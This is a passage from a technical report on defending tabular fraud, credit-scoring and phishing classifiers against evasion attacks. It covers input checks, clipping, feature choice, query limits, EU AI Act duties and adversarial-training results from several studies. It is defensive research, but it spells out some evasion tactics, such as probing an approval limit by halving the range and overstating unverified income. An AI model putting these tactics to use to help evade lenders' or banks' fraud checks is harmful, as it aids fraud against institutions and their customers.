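The dataset is still useful for testing methods. It mixes counts, amounts and categories, it is public, and researchers had already written rules for it by hand, so the mined constraints could be checked. CaFA's feasible success rate on it was 27.3%, nearly twice that of its best rival. This is good evidence that CaFA is the better algorithm on this kind of data, but the rate isn't an estimate of a risk that banks face. It would matter for security if someone profited from the prediction, such as a company that sells lists of prospective clients and earns a fee for each one the model rates as a likely buyer. Such a company could supply false occupations or ages, but it couldn't change the bank's record of past calls.

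## What input checks and feature choice can stop

Outsiders control only part of the record that a classifier scores, so banks, lenders and browser makers can check the values that outsiders supply and build models that rely on values outsiders can't easily change.

### Four kinds of check

Input validation means checking, correcting or rejecting a record before the model scores it. A type and range check covers one feature at a time, while a relational check tests whether features are consistent with each other. Verification compares the record with an outside source, such as income records, a device's history or a domain registry. A statistical check measures how unusual the record is. The table applies all four to invented applications for loans at 1% monthly interest, sent to a lender whose past applicants mostly earned between $30,000 and $150,000.

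| Application | Type and range | Relations | Verification | Statistical oddity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $9,000 over 31.8 months | Fails | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| $9,000 over 36 months at $332.14 a month | Passes | Fails | Passes | May pass |
| $10,000, with a true income of $40,000 stated as $50,000 | Passes | Passes | Fails | Passes |
| $9,000 over 36 months at $298.93 a month, all true | Passes | Passes | Passes | Passes |
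| $10,000, with a true income of $900,000 | Passes | Passes | Passes | Fails |

Type and range checks reject the impossible inputs that plain PGD produces, such as a fraction of a device or a card that is only partly Visa. They don't stop an attack that rounds its values as it runs. The checks reject few honest people if the limits follow from what the features mean, and more if the limits come from past data. A form that caps age at 100 rejects a 101-year-old borrower, and a rule that requires a 1 in every one-hot block rejects an applicant who left a question blank.

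Relational checks reject inconsistent records, such as a loan with the wrong instalment or a page whose links are 100% empty and 20% external. They don't stop an attack that repairs its records after each step. They can also reject honest people whose figures differ by a rounding error or whose circumstances break a rule that is only usually true. For example, the 5,000 rules that Ben-Tov and colleagues mined from bank-marketing data would reject 11.7% of genuine clients. When a feature has an exact formula, correcting its value is better than rejecting the record. A lender that always recalculates the instalment from the amount, rate and term doesn't refuse anyone over a rounding error, and an attacker gains nothing by tampering with the instalment.

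Statistical checks catch the many simple attacks that produce records unlike any the bank has seen, but an attacker can evade them by imitating ordinary customers. The fraud detectors that FRAUD-RLA attacked included a rule against extreme values, yet one detector still accepted 97% of the attacks. Such rules also block genuine customers who are unusual, such as a very high earner or someone paying for a wedding. If a bank refused any payment with a value in the most extreme 10% on any of five independent features, it would turn away 41% of genuine payments.

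### Why feasible evasions pass

Suppose a lender has a perfect check of its domain constraints, one that accepts every record that obeys them and rejects every record that doesn't. Feasible evasions obey the constraints by definition, so the check accepts them all, and the lender faces as many of them as before. The check rejects only altered records that nobody could have turned into a real application.

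The check does make the attacker's search harder. An attacker who could otherwise write any values into a row has to evade the classifier with a valid row. The smallest change that does this can't be smaller than the smallest change possible without the check, and is often larger. In the toy fraud score, a thief limited to real device values had to change the payment twice as much as PGD did.

In FraudBench, Zeng and colleagues tested a validity filter on the Lending Club loans. It removed 99.9% of the successes of an attack that ignored the rules, leaving 3.7 on average. A second attack, which repaired its records and changed only mutable features, produced 2,832.3 valid successes, none of which the filter would stop. A lender that tested its filter against only the first attack would badly overestimate its protection.

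A check on derived features changes little when a borrower fills in a web form, because the lender's own software calculates those features. The check is more useful when outsiders, such as brokers who submit complete records, supply the calculated values, or when an intruder can write to the lender's database.

A stricter check can stop some feasible evasions, but only by rejecting records that a genuine customer could also produce. The check then works as a second classifier, which has its own false alarms and which an attacker can also try to evade. Verification is an exception because it adds information. Two applicants who state an income of $50,000 may have identical rows, and only their payslips show which one is telling the truth.

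### Checking against an outside source

Verification removes false statements if the source is accurate and the attacker doesn't control it. A forged payslip agrees with the false income it supports. A thief who pays from the victim's phone has a genuine device history, and a phisher who takes over an old website gets its registration date. Verification also doesn't stop real changes that have little to do with risk, such as moving spending from one card to another.

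The honest people whom input checks reject tend to have short or irregular histories. A self-employed borrower may have no payslips, someone who has just moved country may have no credit file, and a new shop has a new domain. A lender that treats a missing record as a contradiction will refuse many honest borrowers.

Checks also cost money, so a lender may verify only some applications. Suppose a false statement earns a borrower G if nobody notices and costs the borrower P if the lender finds out. If the lender checks a share q of applications and a check always reveals the lie, lying pays on average only when

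(1 − q)G > qP, or q < G / (G + P).

If a loan is worth $1,000 to the borrower and getting caught cheating would cost them $4,000 in lost credit and legal trouble, checking one application in five removes the expected profit from cheating. A fraudster with a stolen identity loses almost nothing when caught, so the lender would have to check nearly everyone.

The lender can choose which applicants' payslips to check by scoring each application twice, first with the stated income and then with a low but plausible income for that occupation. If the model approves both versions on the same terms, lying about income would not have helped the borrower, so the lender can skip the payslip.

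### What clipping did in FraudBench

FraudBench includes a defence that Zeng and colleagues call input validation. Unlike all the checks above, it clips extreme numbers, replacing any value more than three standard deviations from the mean with the value at that limit, and then lets the model score the record. The table shows the PR-AUC of the neural network under attack, with the standard deviation over three runs. The attack obeyed the rules and changed only mutable features, except on CCFD, which has no usable rules.

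| Data | No defence | With clipping |
|---|---|---|
| CCFD | 0.598 ± 0.262 | 0.572 ± 0.300 |
| IEEE-CIS | 0.412 ± 0.033 | 0.367 ± 0.034 |
| Lending Club | 0.105 ± 0.000 | 0.105 ± 0.000 |
| Sparkov | 0.501 ± 0.033 | 0.326 ± 0.013 |

Clipping helped on none of the four datasets. On Sparkov, PR-AUC fell by far more than the variation between runs. The fall on IEEE-CIS was so small that three runs are too few to tell whether it is real. On Lending Club, the attack had already pushed PR-AUC to about its minimum, so it could hardly fall further.

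Clipping couldn't do much good because the attack could move each numeric feature by at most 0.1 standard deviations. A value one standard deviation above the mean could rise only to 1.1, far below the clipping limit of three. Clipping therefore undoes the attack only on values that were already near the limit or beyond it.

Clipping can easily do harm. Suppose payments average $100 with a standard deviation of $200. Clipping at three standard deviations turns a $5,000 payment into a $700 one, so the model receives the same value for both, even though very large payments may be the most likely to be fraudulent. Clipping also alters many ordinary records when a dataset has many features. With 300 independent, bell-shaped features, more than half of all genuine records would have at least one value clipped. Real features are neither independent nor bell-shaped, so this is only a rough guide.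 The comparison covers only attacked records, and some of the loss on Sparkov might appear without any attack.

These results are good evidence that clipping is a poor defence against small changes. They aren't evidence for or against verification, which FraudBench didn't test, or relational checks, which would have rejected none of the masked attack's records because all of them were valid.

### Relying on features that are costly to change

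A model is harder to evade if it relies mostly on features the attacker can't change. FraudBench's online payments model apparently already did, which would explain why few evasions still succeeded once the attack was barred from changing those features. A bank whose model relies on features the attacker can change would have to retrain it for the same protection, and may lose accuracy. In the phishing study by Allagan and colleagues, for example, training on eight mostly infrastructure features more than doubled XGBoost's error rate without making the median evasion harder, because one feature that was easy to change remained.

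An account's past use already gives banks a good source of features that an attacker can't easily control. Lunghi and colleagues observe that features which combine many transactions limit what an attacker can do. A thief who chooses to spend $249 can't control whether that amount is normal for the card. These features are less useful for new customers, who have no history, and for existing customers whose habits change when they move house or have a child.

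Lunghi and colleagues cite an argument from image research that some features predict well but are brittle and make no sense to people, and that removing them from the training data would make models more robust. For fraud and credit, the cost of changing a feature is probably a better guide to whether to remove it than whether people understand it. An email domain, for example, is easy to understand, but Kireev and colleagues assumed that changing one costs 20 cents.

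How a developer calculates a feature also affects how hard it is to manipulate. A phisher can lower the share of external links on a page by adding hidden internal links, but this doesn't lower the number of external links. A model that used the number would resist that trick, though it might flag more large legitimate sites, which also link to many others. Several gradient-boosting programs also let the developer require that the score never fall when a chosen feature rises. If a phishing score can't fall as the number of internal links rises, and no other feature in the model depends on that number, adding internal links doesn't help the phisher.

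Whether to drop a feature that attackers can easily change depends on how many of them exploit it. Suppose a fraud model that uses the email domain catches 80% of ordinary frauds but only 20% of frauds by thieves who know to change the domain. A model without the feature catches 70% of both. The second model catches more fraud overall only if those thieves commit more than one in six frauds. Nobody has published a reliable estimate of that share for card fraud, so a bank would have to look for signs of it in its own data.

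### Derived features as a defence

In *Unified Framework*, Simonetto and colleagues proposed adding features instead of removing them. The defender calculates new features from existing ones and trains the model on both. Each new feature adds a constraint, because its value must match the features it was calculated from. They designed these constraints to be non-convex, which means a point between two valid records may be invalid, so an attack algorithm can't simply move in a straight line from one to the other. They report that this protected models about as well as retraining them on adversarial examples.

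For example, a lender could add a feature that is 1 if exactly one of the loan amount and the income is above average, and 0 otherwise. Suppose the average loan amount is $15,000 and the average income is $70,000. The feature is 1 for an applicant who earns $60,000 and asks for $16,000, but 0 if the applicant asks for $14,900 instead. A gradient attack that lowers the amount in small steps has to switch the feature to 0 when the amount reaches $15,000, but the gradient doesn't indicate when to make the switch.

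The applicant avoids this difficulty by typing a smaller amount, from which the lender's software calculates the new feature. The defence therefore hinders people who edit rows more than people who edit applications. Testing with a distance budget can make the defence look even more effective than it is. Changing the feature from 1 to 0 moves it a full unit, so a test with a straight-line budget of 0.5 would treat this applicant as unable to evade the model, although they only had to ask for $1,100 less.

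A fairer test of the defence would use an attack that recalculates derived features after each step and doesn't count changes to them against its budget. The defence might still help, because the added features can make the score jump in ways an applicant wouldn't expect. But a genetic search doesn't need the score to change smoothly, and an attacker who can query the real system doesn't need to know the derived features.

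### Limits on queries

Many black-box attacks query the model repeatedly, so a defender can slow them by limiting how often each user can query it. If a lender accepts one application per person every ten days, a search with 30 attempts takes about ten months. A fraudster with 30 stolen identities could finish it in a day. The limit is therefore weak where identities, cards or internet addresses are cheap, and it doesn't protect a detector that runs in the attacker's own browser, where the defender can't restrict queries.

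Attackers can also reduce the number of queries they make. Lunghi and colleagues describe the ZOO attack, which estimates the model's gradients from its outputs and tries the more important features first, partly so that the defender won't notice an unusual number of queries. Other attacks use only the model's decisions. A mimicry attack, which copies the characteristics of normal behaviour, may need no queries, so a query limit won't stop it.

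Every query a thief makes is also a real payment that they can't take back. Lunghi and colleagues compare the thief's choices to the secretary problem, in which an employer interviews candidates in random order and must accept or reject each one on the spot. In the version they cite, an attacker sees n opportunities one at a time and must succeed at k of them, without knowing whether a better one will come later. When attempts are limited, each wrong choice hurts the attacker more.

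### What a refusal reveals

Even a refusal without a reason gives the attacker information. If a thief knows that the model's approval limit is between $0 and $400, and that only the amount matters, the thief can find the limit to within $10 in six attempted payments by halving the range each time. Leaving out the reason slows the search when several features matter, because the thief can't tell which one to change.

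Delaying decisions can further slow an attacker's probing of the classifier. A lender can take days to answer and can answer applications in batches, but a shop needs a decision on a card payment within seconds. The bank can instead approve a doubtful payment and block the card after a later review, at the risk of losing the money. Both methods also affect honest customers, who wait longer or find that their card has stopped working without knowing why.

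US and EU laws give loan applicants some right to an explanation. The US Equal Credit Opportunity Act requires lenders that reject an application to give specific reasons or tell the applicant how to get them. In the EU, the General Data Protection Regulation entitles people to meaningful information about the logic of certain automated decisions, and the 2023 directive on consumer credit lets borrowers request an explanation and human review of an automated credit assessment.

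Explaining why a loan was refused can help both honest and dishonest applicants. An applicant who is told that their income is too low can wait for a pay rise, ask for a smaller loan, or overstate their income. This overlap is greatest with counterfactual explanations, which tell applicants what small change would have led to approval. An algorithm that finds such a change solves almost the same problem as an evasion attack.

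Lenders can reduce this conflict without hiding their reasons. If a lender verifies income, telling applicants that income was the problem does little to help them cheat. The lender can also name the main reasons without publishing the exact threshold, although applicants then won't know how much they need to improve. The conflict is greatest for features that are easy to change, hard to verify and important to the model, which is another reason not to rely on them.

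### Human review

A reviewer who sees only the row of features may be unable to recognise a feasible evasion, because an honest customer could have produced the same row. Reviewers are more useful when they can telephone the cardholder, ask for a document or notice that 20 applications share an address.

Banks mostly review what the model flags, and a successful evasion isn't flagged. At the Luxembourg bank whose overdraft model Ghamizi and colleagues tested, for instance, employees reviewed proposed refusals, while approved payments went through without review. Reviewing some approvals would help catch evasions, but random samples find little when fraud is rare. In the earlier example of 100,000 payments, the model approved 98,866, of which 34 were fraudulent. An analyst checking a random 1% of the approvals would review about 989 payments and find a fraud in roughly one out of three such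 samples.

A random sample is still useful for measurement, because over many months it can reveal kinds of fraud that the model never flags. Reviewing the largest approvals, or those that depended on an unverified statement, makes more sense for stopping losses. Such reviews suit loans better than card payments, because loans are fewer and larger. Other defences can catch some of the remaining fraud, provided they don't rely on the same features.

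### What the EU AI Act asks of lenders

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on systems it classes as high-risk. Under Annex III, these include systems that evaluate people's creditworthiness or set their credit scores, but not systems that detect financial fraud. According to Recital 58, credit scores affect access to housing, electricity and telecommunications, and scoring may discriminate.

According to the European Commission's *Article 15* page, a high-risk system must reach an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout its life. It must be as resilient as possible to errors and inconsistencies, including those from its interaction with people. It must also resist attempts by "unauthorised third parties" to alter its outputs by exploiting vulnerabilities. Its defences must include, "where appropriate", ways to prevent, detect and respond to adversarial examples.

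It isn't obvious how these words apply to a borrower. Someone who applies under a stolen identity fits "unauthorised third party" quite well. A borrower who truthfully asks for a smaller loan is using the system as intended. One who overstates their income may apply but isn't allowed to give false information, and could fall under either the provision on attacks or the one on errors and inconsistencies. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte et al., 2025) distinguishes changes in a model's output that an attacker causes from those with other causes, such as a shift in the data. It finds shortcomings in the Act's provisions on both robustness and cybersecurity.

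Article 15 also sets no numerical requirement for robustness. Providers must declare their system's accuracy in its instructions, and the Commission must encourage benchmarks and measurement methods. The result could depend on the method used, as it did for FraudBench's loan model.

The exception for fraud detection is narrow. Under the Commission's non-binding draft guidelines of May 2026, fraud detection must be the system's main intended purpose, and the exception doesn't cover money-laundering checks, according to DLA Piper's *EU Commission draft guidelines on classification of "high-risk" AI systems* (2026). Those checks often fall outside the high-risk category anyway, because they don't assess creditworthiness. But according to William Fry's *High Risk AI in Financial Services*, they can fall within it if the lender links them to credit assessment and intends them for both purposes.

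By the same reasoning, a model that only scores card payments for fraud would be outside this category even without the exception. The exception matters more for a system that detects false loan applications. If a lender uses one model both to spot false statements and to set the credit score, the lender can rely on the exception only if fraud detection is the model's main purpose. The recital is narrower than the annex because it mentions only fraud detection systems "provided for by Union law".

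Article 15 of the EU AI Act applies to credit models but not to card-fraud models, even though card-fraud models face thieves every day. This fits the Act's purpose in this category, which is to protect the people being scored rather than the bank's money. Other EU rules on payments and on banks' computer systems still apply to fraud models.

The AI Act's duties for credit scoring were due to start on 2 August 2026, but Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, adopted in July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027, partly because technical standards were lacking. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* timeline, updated in October 2026, lists one published standard, on quality management, and the others as still in development. Lenders therefore have no harmonised standard for deciding how much resistance to evasion is appropriate.

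A credit model already in service on that date comes under the duties only if its design later changes significantly. A lender that rebuilds its model on features that are harder to manipulate might therefore trigger those duties, including a formal conformity assessment, while a lender that leaves a weak model unchanged would not.

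## Training models on feasible attacks

Input checks let feasible evasions through, so a bank or lender that wants to catch them has to change the model. In adversarial training, the developer alters records to fool the model during training, then trains it on those records with their true labels. The training is constraint-aware if the altered records obey the domain constraints.

### The min-max objective

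Ordinary training searches for parameters θ that make the model's average loss small. Adversarial training searches for parameters that keep the loss small after an attacker has altered each record in the most damaging way:

min over θ of the average over (x, y) of [ max over x′ in S(x) of L( f_θ(x′), y ) ].

The inner maximum is an evasion attack, and the outer minimum is ordinary training on the records the attack produces. S(x) is the set of records the attacker could substitute for x.

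| Kind of training | Records in S(x) |
|---|---|
| Standard | All x′ within a distance ε of x |
| Constraint-aware | Those that also obey the domain constraints and differ only in mutable features |
| Cost-bounded | Feasible records that cost at most ε to reach |
| Utility-bounded | Feasible records that cost at most g(x) − τ, the attacker's gain minus the profit they insist on |

If S(x) contains impossible records, the model may lose useful information without any benefit. In the toy fraud score, a distance budget of 0.5 lets the device feature change from 1 to 0.5. A model trained against that change would rely less on the device, even if no thief could obtain a known device. If S(x) leaves out something that attackers can do, the model isn't trained to resist it.

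The objective also keeps the label y fixed, which suits fraud better than credit. A purchase on a stolen card is still fraud if the thief spends $249 instead of $400. But a smaller loan may be less likely to default, and a lender that kept the default label would train its model to ignore a real reduction in risk. The lender would do better to limit the training attack to changes that don't affect repayment, such as overstating income.

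### Why feasible examples are slow to make

Training repeats the inner attack on every pass through the data, because a record that fooled an earlier version of the model may not fool the current one. Even with a fast attack such as PGD, this takes 8–10 times as much computation as ordinary neural network training, according to Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and colleagues in *On The Empirical Effectiveness of Unrealistic Adversarial Hardening Against Realistic Adversarial Attacks*.

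Realistic attacks took 3.8 to 22,650 times as long as unrealistic ones on the three tasks that Dyrmishi and colleagues timed. The gap was largest for Windows malware, where PGD altered a row of features in 0.002 seconds, while an attack that edits the program file and checks that it still works took 45.3 seconds. At those speeds, 1,500 examples would take three seconds with PGD and 19 hours with the realistic attack.

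Payments and loans don't need that kind of check, but searching for a cheap evasion is still slow. The greedy search that Kireev and colleagues use to attack trained models needs thousands of model evaluations and can take seconds per record. At two seconds each, one pass over 100,000 records would take more than two days, and they trained their payment models for 400 passes.

A developer can save time by attacking the finished model once and retraining it on the resulting adversarial examples, or by using adversarial examples only in the last few training passes. Both shortcuts train the model on fewer attacks that target its current weaknesses.

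### A weighted distance in place of the search

Kireev and colleagues avoid the search during training by replacing the feasible records with a simpler set that PGD can handle. For a category, they take the one-hot columns and charge in proportion to how far the columns move:

cost = price of the cheapest change × ½ × ‖x′ᵢ − xᵢ‖₁.

The last term adds up the sizes of the changes in all the columns. A complete change of category moves one column from 1 to 0 and another from 0 to 1, a total change of 2, for which the formula gives the full cost. If a card costs $20, moving from (1, 0) to (0.5, 0.5) costs $10.

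For a numerical feature, the method sets a fixed cost per unit of change, which can differ between increases and decreases. If the cost isn't proportional to the change, the method rescales the feature first. In the model of credit piggybacking, replacing the score x with log₂(1 − x) means each round changes the rescaled score by the same amount, so a fixed cost per unit works.

The changes whose total cost stays within the budget form a weighted L1 ball, a region in which expensive features can move less than cheap ones. After each gradient step, the training moves the record back into this region by shrinking its changes:

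δᵢ ← sign(δᵢ) × max( |δᵢ| − λwᵢ, 0 ).

δᵢ is the change in feature i, wᵢ is its price, and λ is just large enough to bring the total cost down to the budget. A change of card type, which costs $20, therefore shrinks by 200 times as much as a change of device type, which costs $0.10. Training takes 20 of these steps for each attack.

The relaxed set contains every feasible record within the budget, along with impossible ones such as the half-changed card. The training is therefore cost-aware but not strictly constraint-aware. A model that withstood every record in the relaxed set would also withstand the real attacker, but the training doesn't guarantee this because PGD may miss the most damaging record.

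Kireev and colleagues use the same method to defend against profit-seeking attackers, but give each record its own budget, g(x) − τ, or zero if that is negative. A smaller τ makes the defence stricter, because it also covers attackers who would accept a smaller profit.

### What cost-aware training achieved

A defence is worth using only if it beats two simple alternatives. One is an undefended model, which had an accuracy of 75.5% on the IEEE-CIS payments and 68.0% on the Home Credit loans. The other is a model in which every feature that the attacker can change is set to zero. The attacker can't alter this model's output, but its accuracy was only 68.5% on payments and 55.6% on loans. If adversarial training lowers accuracy on payments by more than seven percentage points, setting the three changeable features to zero is therefore the better choice.

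Training against a fixed budget worked when the attacker also had a fixed budget. Attackers made a substantial profit only if they spent more than the defender had assumed. But training against a $30 attacker reduced accuracy on payments so much that deleting the three features the attacker could change would have been better. This is probably because $30 buys all three changes, so the model can't rely on any of those features.

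Training with a separate budget for each record also worked against the attacker it was designed for. On payments, an attacker succeeded only by accepting a smaller profit than the τ used in training. On home loans, training with a τ of $1 million cut attackers' success rate by 40% without affecting accuracy, although only loans worth more than $1 million were attacked during training.

The two kinds of training differed most when the defender had misjudged the attacker. On home loans, training against a fixed budget gave little protection from a profit-seeking attacker, and with a budget of $4,000 the attacker's average utility rose. That budget covers less than half a round of credit piggybacking, while someone who stands to gain hundreds of thousands of dollars would pay for several rounds. The rise may also be partly because Kireev and colleagues average utility over successful attacks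 only. A defence that blocks attacks on small loans leaves the large ones in the average, so the average can rise even if the attacker's total profit falls.

Profit-based training improved robustness against both kinds of attacker, so Kireev and colleagues prefer it for defenders who don't know what the attacker wants. The results were less predictable when the attacker could also change the payment amount. Every model trained this way was still more robust than an undefended one, but some models trained with a large τ were more robust than models trained with a small one, the reverse of what the method should produce. Kireev and colleagues suggest this is because the training assumes a fixed gain.

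### Adversarial training in FraudBench

Zeng and colleagues trained FraudBench's neural network on examples from the gradient attack CAPGD, using the same attack budget as in the test. The table gives PR-AUC. The test attack was constrained by the rules and changed only mutable features, except on CCFD, which has no usable rules.

| Data | No defence, before attack | No defence, under attack | Adversarial training, under attack | Ensemble, under attack |
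|---|---|---|---|---|
| CCFD | 0.683 | 0.598 | 0.580 | 0.794 |
| IEEE-CIS | 0.433 | 0.412 | 0.453 | 0.030 |
| Lending Club | 0.308 | 0.105 | 0.316 | 0.108 |
| Sparkov | 0.626 | 0.501 | 0.577 | 0.093 |

The gain on Lending Club is large and consistent, with a standard deviation of 0.004 over three runs. The attack made the undefended model rank borrowers worse than chance, while the defended model under attack ranked them about as well as the undefended model did before any attack.

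The gains on IEEE-CIS and Sparkov are less certain, because they are only one to three times the standard deviation between runs. On IEEE-CIS, training raised PR-AUC by 0.041, but the attack had lowered it by only 0.021, so resistance to the attack can't explain the whole gain. Training on altered records may also have made the network slightly better on ordinary payments, or the difference may be due to chance. Zeng and colleagues report PR-AUC before attack only for undefended models, so their results don't directly show how training affected performance on unaltered data.

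On CCFD, the training made no clear difference. The standard deviation there was above 0.2, which would hide anything but a very large effect.

The ensemble had the best result on CCFD but did no better than a random ranking on IEEE-CIS. Zeng and colleagues warn that this column compares families of models and doesn't test a way to defend the neural network. CAPGD also can't get gradients from the ensemble's XGBoost model, so the attack on the ensemble may not have been quite the same. The column gives no reason to expect that averaging several undefended models will protect a bank.

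### Carrying a change through to the computed features

A thief changes a payment, but the bank's model mostly uses features the bank computes from many payments. *Adversarial training for tabular data with attack propagation* (Melo, Bravo and colleagues, 2023) describes a method from the fraud-detection company Feedzai that alters the raw payment and then updates the computed features to match.

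Some updates are exact. If a card's payments in the past hour total $1,200 and the thief cuts the current one from $100 to $50, the new total is $1,150. If the thief switches to another card, the number of payments on the card in the past day resets to 1. The program also replaces all the card's details at once with those of another card in the data. This avoids a weakness in the payment tests by Kireev and colleagues, where the card's type could change while its other details stayed the same.

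Changing the time of a payment is harder, because it changes which other payments fall within the past hour or day. Recalculating the affected features for every trial would be too slow, so Melo and colleagues estimate them. For a busy merchant, they look up the average for the new hour. For a single card, where one payment matters more, they use regression models trained on payments whose times they had shifted by between a minute and a week. They discarded the features that these models estimated badly and found that the fraud model performed about as well without them.

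The attack has a cost limit on a scale from 0 to 100, which they set after interviewing fraud experts.

| Change | Cost |
|---|---|
| Network details, such as the internet address | 3 |
| Location | 4 |
| Time of the payment | Up to 18 |
| Amount | Up to 26 |
| New card number, other card details unchanged | 33 |
| Completely different card | 49 |

Training then follows a loop:

1. Take a share of the frauds in the training data. A share of 5% worked well.
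2. Search for the changes to each raw payment that lower its fraud score most within the cost limit.
3. Update the computed features.
4. Put the altered frauds into the training data and add more trees to the model.
5. Attack the frauds in a validation set, and stop once the model's performance under attack has settled.

The model is a gradient-boosted tree ensemble, so the gradient-based training of Kireev and colleagues doesn't work on it. The data were about 34 million real online payments, 1.2% of them fraudulent. Melo and colleagues trained on the first ten weeks, validated on the next four and tested on the last six. This is a more realistic test than a random split because a bank has to predict later payments from earlier ones.

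Each model's score is the average share of frauds it catches while flagging no more than 1% of genuine payments. The undefended model scored 0.42 without an attack. Its score fell by about 30% under moderate attacks and to the level of random guessing under the most aggressive ones. Adversarial training largely prevented these losses, but without an attack, the adversarially trained models scored 4–7% lower than the undefended one, or about 0.39 at worst.

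Whether this trade-off is worthwhile depends on how many fraudsters adapt. The measure is an average over frauds, so a model's score on a mix of ordinary and adapted frauds is a weighted average of its scores on the two kinds. Suppose the attack lowers the undefended model's score by 30%, while the trained model scores 7% below the undefended model's score on ordinary frauds, whether or not the frauds are adapted. The trained model then does better overall only if more than 23% of frauds are adapted. If the trained model's loss is 4%, the threshold falls to 13%. If the attack reduces the undefended model to random guessing, the threshold is 7% or less. These thresholds are on the low side because they assume that attacks don't hurt the trained model at all.

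Melo and colleagues acknowledge that the costs are illustrative, and the data are private. Still, this is the most useful of these studies for a bank because it uses the kinds of model and features that banks rely on.

### Whether cheap, unrealistic examples are enough

If training a model on impossible records also protected it against feasible attacks, developers could skip the slow search for feasible records. Dyrmishi and colleagues compared training on impossible records with training on feasible ones across three tasks. For one dataset from each task, the table shows the model's accuracy under a realistic attack.

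| Task | No hardening | Trained on cheap examples | Trained on realistic examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Botnet traffic | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Film reviews | 5.5% | 9.3% | 17.7% |
| Windows malware | 76.3% | 76.8% | 95.2% |

In botnet detection, training on PGD examples gave full protection against realistic attacks, although none of the examples obeyed the rules of network traffic. It also reduced the model's performance on ordinary traffic less than training on realistic examples did. For film reviews, the attack that needed less computation inserted typing errors, while the realistic one swapped words for synonyms. Training on typing errors gave only part of the protection that training on synonym swaps did. In malware detection, training on PGD examples gave almost no protection.

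Adding more examples didn't help. After training on typing errors for four times as long, the review classifier still performed worse than the one trained on synonyms, and quadrupling the number of unrealistic malware examples made no difference. Dyrmishi and colleagues conclude that if a small batch of unrealistic examples doesn't improve a model, a large one won't either.

They give three conditions under which examples that take little compute to generate help in training. The examples must move records in much the same direction as realistic attacks, move them about as far, and change the same features. Cosine similarity measures how closely the directions match, and is 1 if two changes point the same way and 0 if they are unrelated. It was 0.88 for botnets and 0.89 for film reviews but only 0.39 for malware. In the botnet data, both kinds of attack changed the same feature most, the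 number of bytes sent from one port.

This explains the failure on malware better than it explains the difference between the other two tasks. Unrealistic and realistic attacks were about as similar in direction for botnets as for film reviews, and they were closer in size for the reviews, yet training on unrealistic examples worked far better for botnets. Dyrmishi and colleagues point out that the typing errors reached only a small part of the region that the synonyms covered, so coverage probably also matters.

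The malware test also included MOEVA, a genetic search constrained by rules about the features. All its examples obeyed the rules, but training on them slightly lowered accuracy under the realistic attack, from 76.3% to 75.8%. Obeying the rules was evidently not enough to make the examples resemble what an attacker does to a real file. Phishing pages may have the same problem, because editing a page's code can change many features at once. Examples made by changing feature values directly are probably a better guide to real attacks on loan applications, where the applicant fills in some of the features.

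None of the three tasks involves payments or credit. A bank could apply the conditions itself by making a few hundred feasible examples with a slow attack and comparing them with examples from PGD before choosing an attack.

### More than 200 models, with and without synthetic data

TabularBench, by Simonetto and colleagues, covers more than 200 neural networks on five tasks, including credit and phishing. The attack, CAA, combines CAPGD and MOEVA. In the table, the arrow points from the result with ordinary training to the result with adversarial training, both without synthetic data.

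| Network | Credit, before attack | Credit, under attack | Phishing, before attack | Phishing, under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TabTransformer | 69.5 → 73.9% | 7.9 → 70.3% | 93.6 → 93.9% | 8.9 → 56.7% |
| RLN | 68.3 → 69.5% | 0.0 → 63.0% | 94.4 → 95.2% | 10.8 → 56.2% |
| VIME | 67.0 → 65.5% | 2.4 → 10.4% | 92.5 → 93.4% | 49.5 → 69.8% |
| STG | 66.4 → 15.6% | 53.6 → 12.1% | 93.3 → 94.3% | 58.0 → 90.0% |
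| TabNet | 67.4 → 0.0% | 0.4 → 0.0% | 93.4 → 99.5% | 11.0 → 91.8% |

Adversarial training greatly improved two of the credit models, but it did little for VIME and ruined STG and TabNet. Simonetto and colleagues write that it improves accuracy under attack in every case, though their figures for STG and TabNet on credit contradict this. Such a collapse is easy to notice before a lender uses the model, but it means that developers can't assume adversarial training will help.

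As in the earlier tests of CAA, these percentages cover only the class that an attacker would want to disguise, so they measure recall and leave out false alarms. A model can raise its recall, with or without an attack, by flagging more cases overall. TabNet's 99.5% on phishing may be a real improvement, but the table doesn't show how many legitimate sites the model would block.

Simonetto and colleagues also added synthetic records from six generators, enough to multiply each dataset a hundredfold. No generator was best everywhere, but the simplest, Cutmix, was often the best choice for robustness. It builds each new record by taking half the features from one real record and half from another of the same class. This can combine one loan's amount with another's instalment, which breaks the instalment formula unless the developer repairs the result. On the phishing data, some networks trained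 on synthetic records without adversarial training were more robust than networks that had adversarial training alone.

Synthetic data helped most against attacks that made larger changes. When the attack budget rose from 0.5 to 5, the TabNet phishing model's accuracy under attack fell to zero with adversarial training alone, but stayed above 40% when training also used synthetic records.

The benchmark also supports testing with feasible attacks. Among models with ordinary training, robustness to attacks that ignored the constraints was unrelated to robustness to attacks that obeyed them. Attacks that ignore the constraints are therefore a poor way to measure a model's safety, although their examples are easier to generate and may sometimes be good enough for training.

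### Changing the examples instead of the model

A tabular foundation model is a large neural network already trained on many synthetic tables. A lender can use it without further training by supplying a table of past loans and their outcomes, called the context. The model uses these examples to classify a new application. In *On the Robustness of Tabular Foundation Models*, Djilani, Simonetto and colleagues (2025) attacked two such models, TabPFNv2 and TabICL, and tried two defences.

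One defence is ordinary adversarial training, which adjusts the model's parameters. The other changes the context instead. It divides the context into five parts and attacks the records in one part while the model uses the other four as examples. It then puts the altered records into the context with their correct labels. It does this for each part in turn and repeats the whole process for up to 20 rounds. Each attack starts from the original records, so the changes don't build up.

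The table shows recall under CAA. Both defences trained on CAA with a budget of 0.3, and the test allowed 0.5.

| Model | Defence | Credit | Phishing |
|---|---|---|---|
| TabPFNv2 | None | 9.0% | 25.2% |
| TabPFNv2 | Changed parameters | 12.0% | 31.2% |
| TabPFNv2 | Changed context | 41.2% | 69.4% |
| TabICL | None | 10.2% | 20.2% |
| TabICL | Changed parameters | 20.4% | 22.6% |
| TabICL | Changed context | 39.6% | 75.6% |

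Changing the context worked much better and barely affected performance on unaltered data. Djilani and colleagues suggest that these models rely more on their context than on their parameters on new tasks. The protection was still weaker than the best that specialised networks achieved with adversarial training. In the same tests, TabTransformer kept 69.9% on credit and STG kept 89.8% on phishing.

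These attacks assume the attacker has the full context. When the attacker worked from a copy of TabPFNv2 with only a tenth of the context, the undefended model kept 46.0% on credit. A lender therefore has a security reason, as well as a duty to its customers, to keep its context examples secret.

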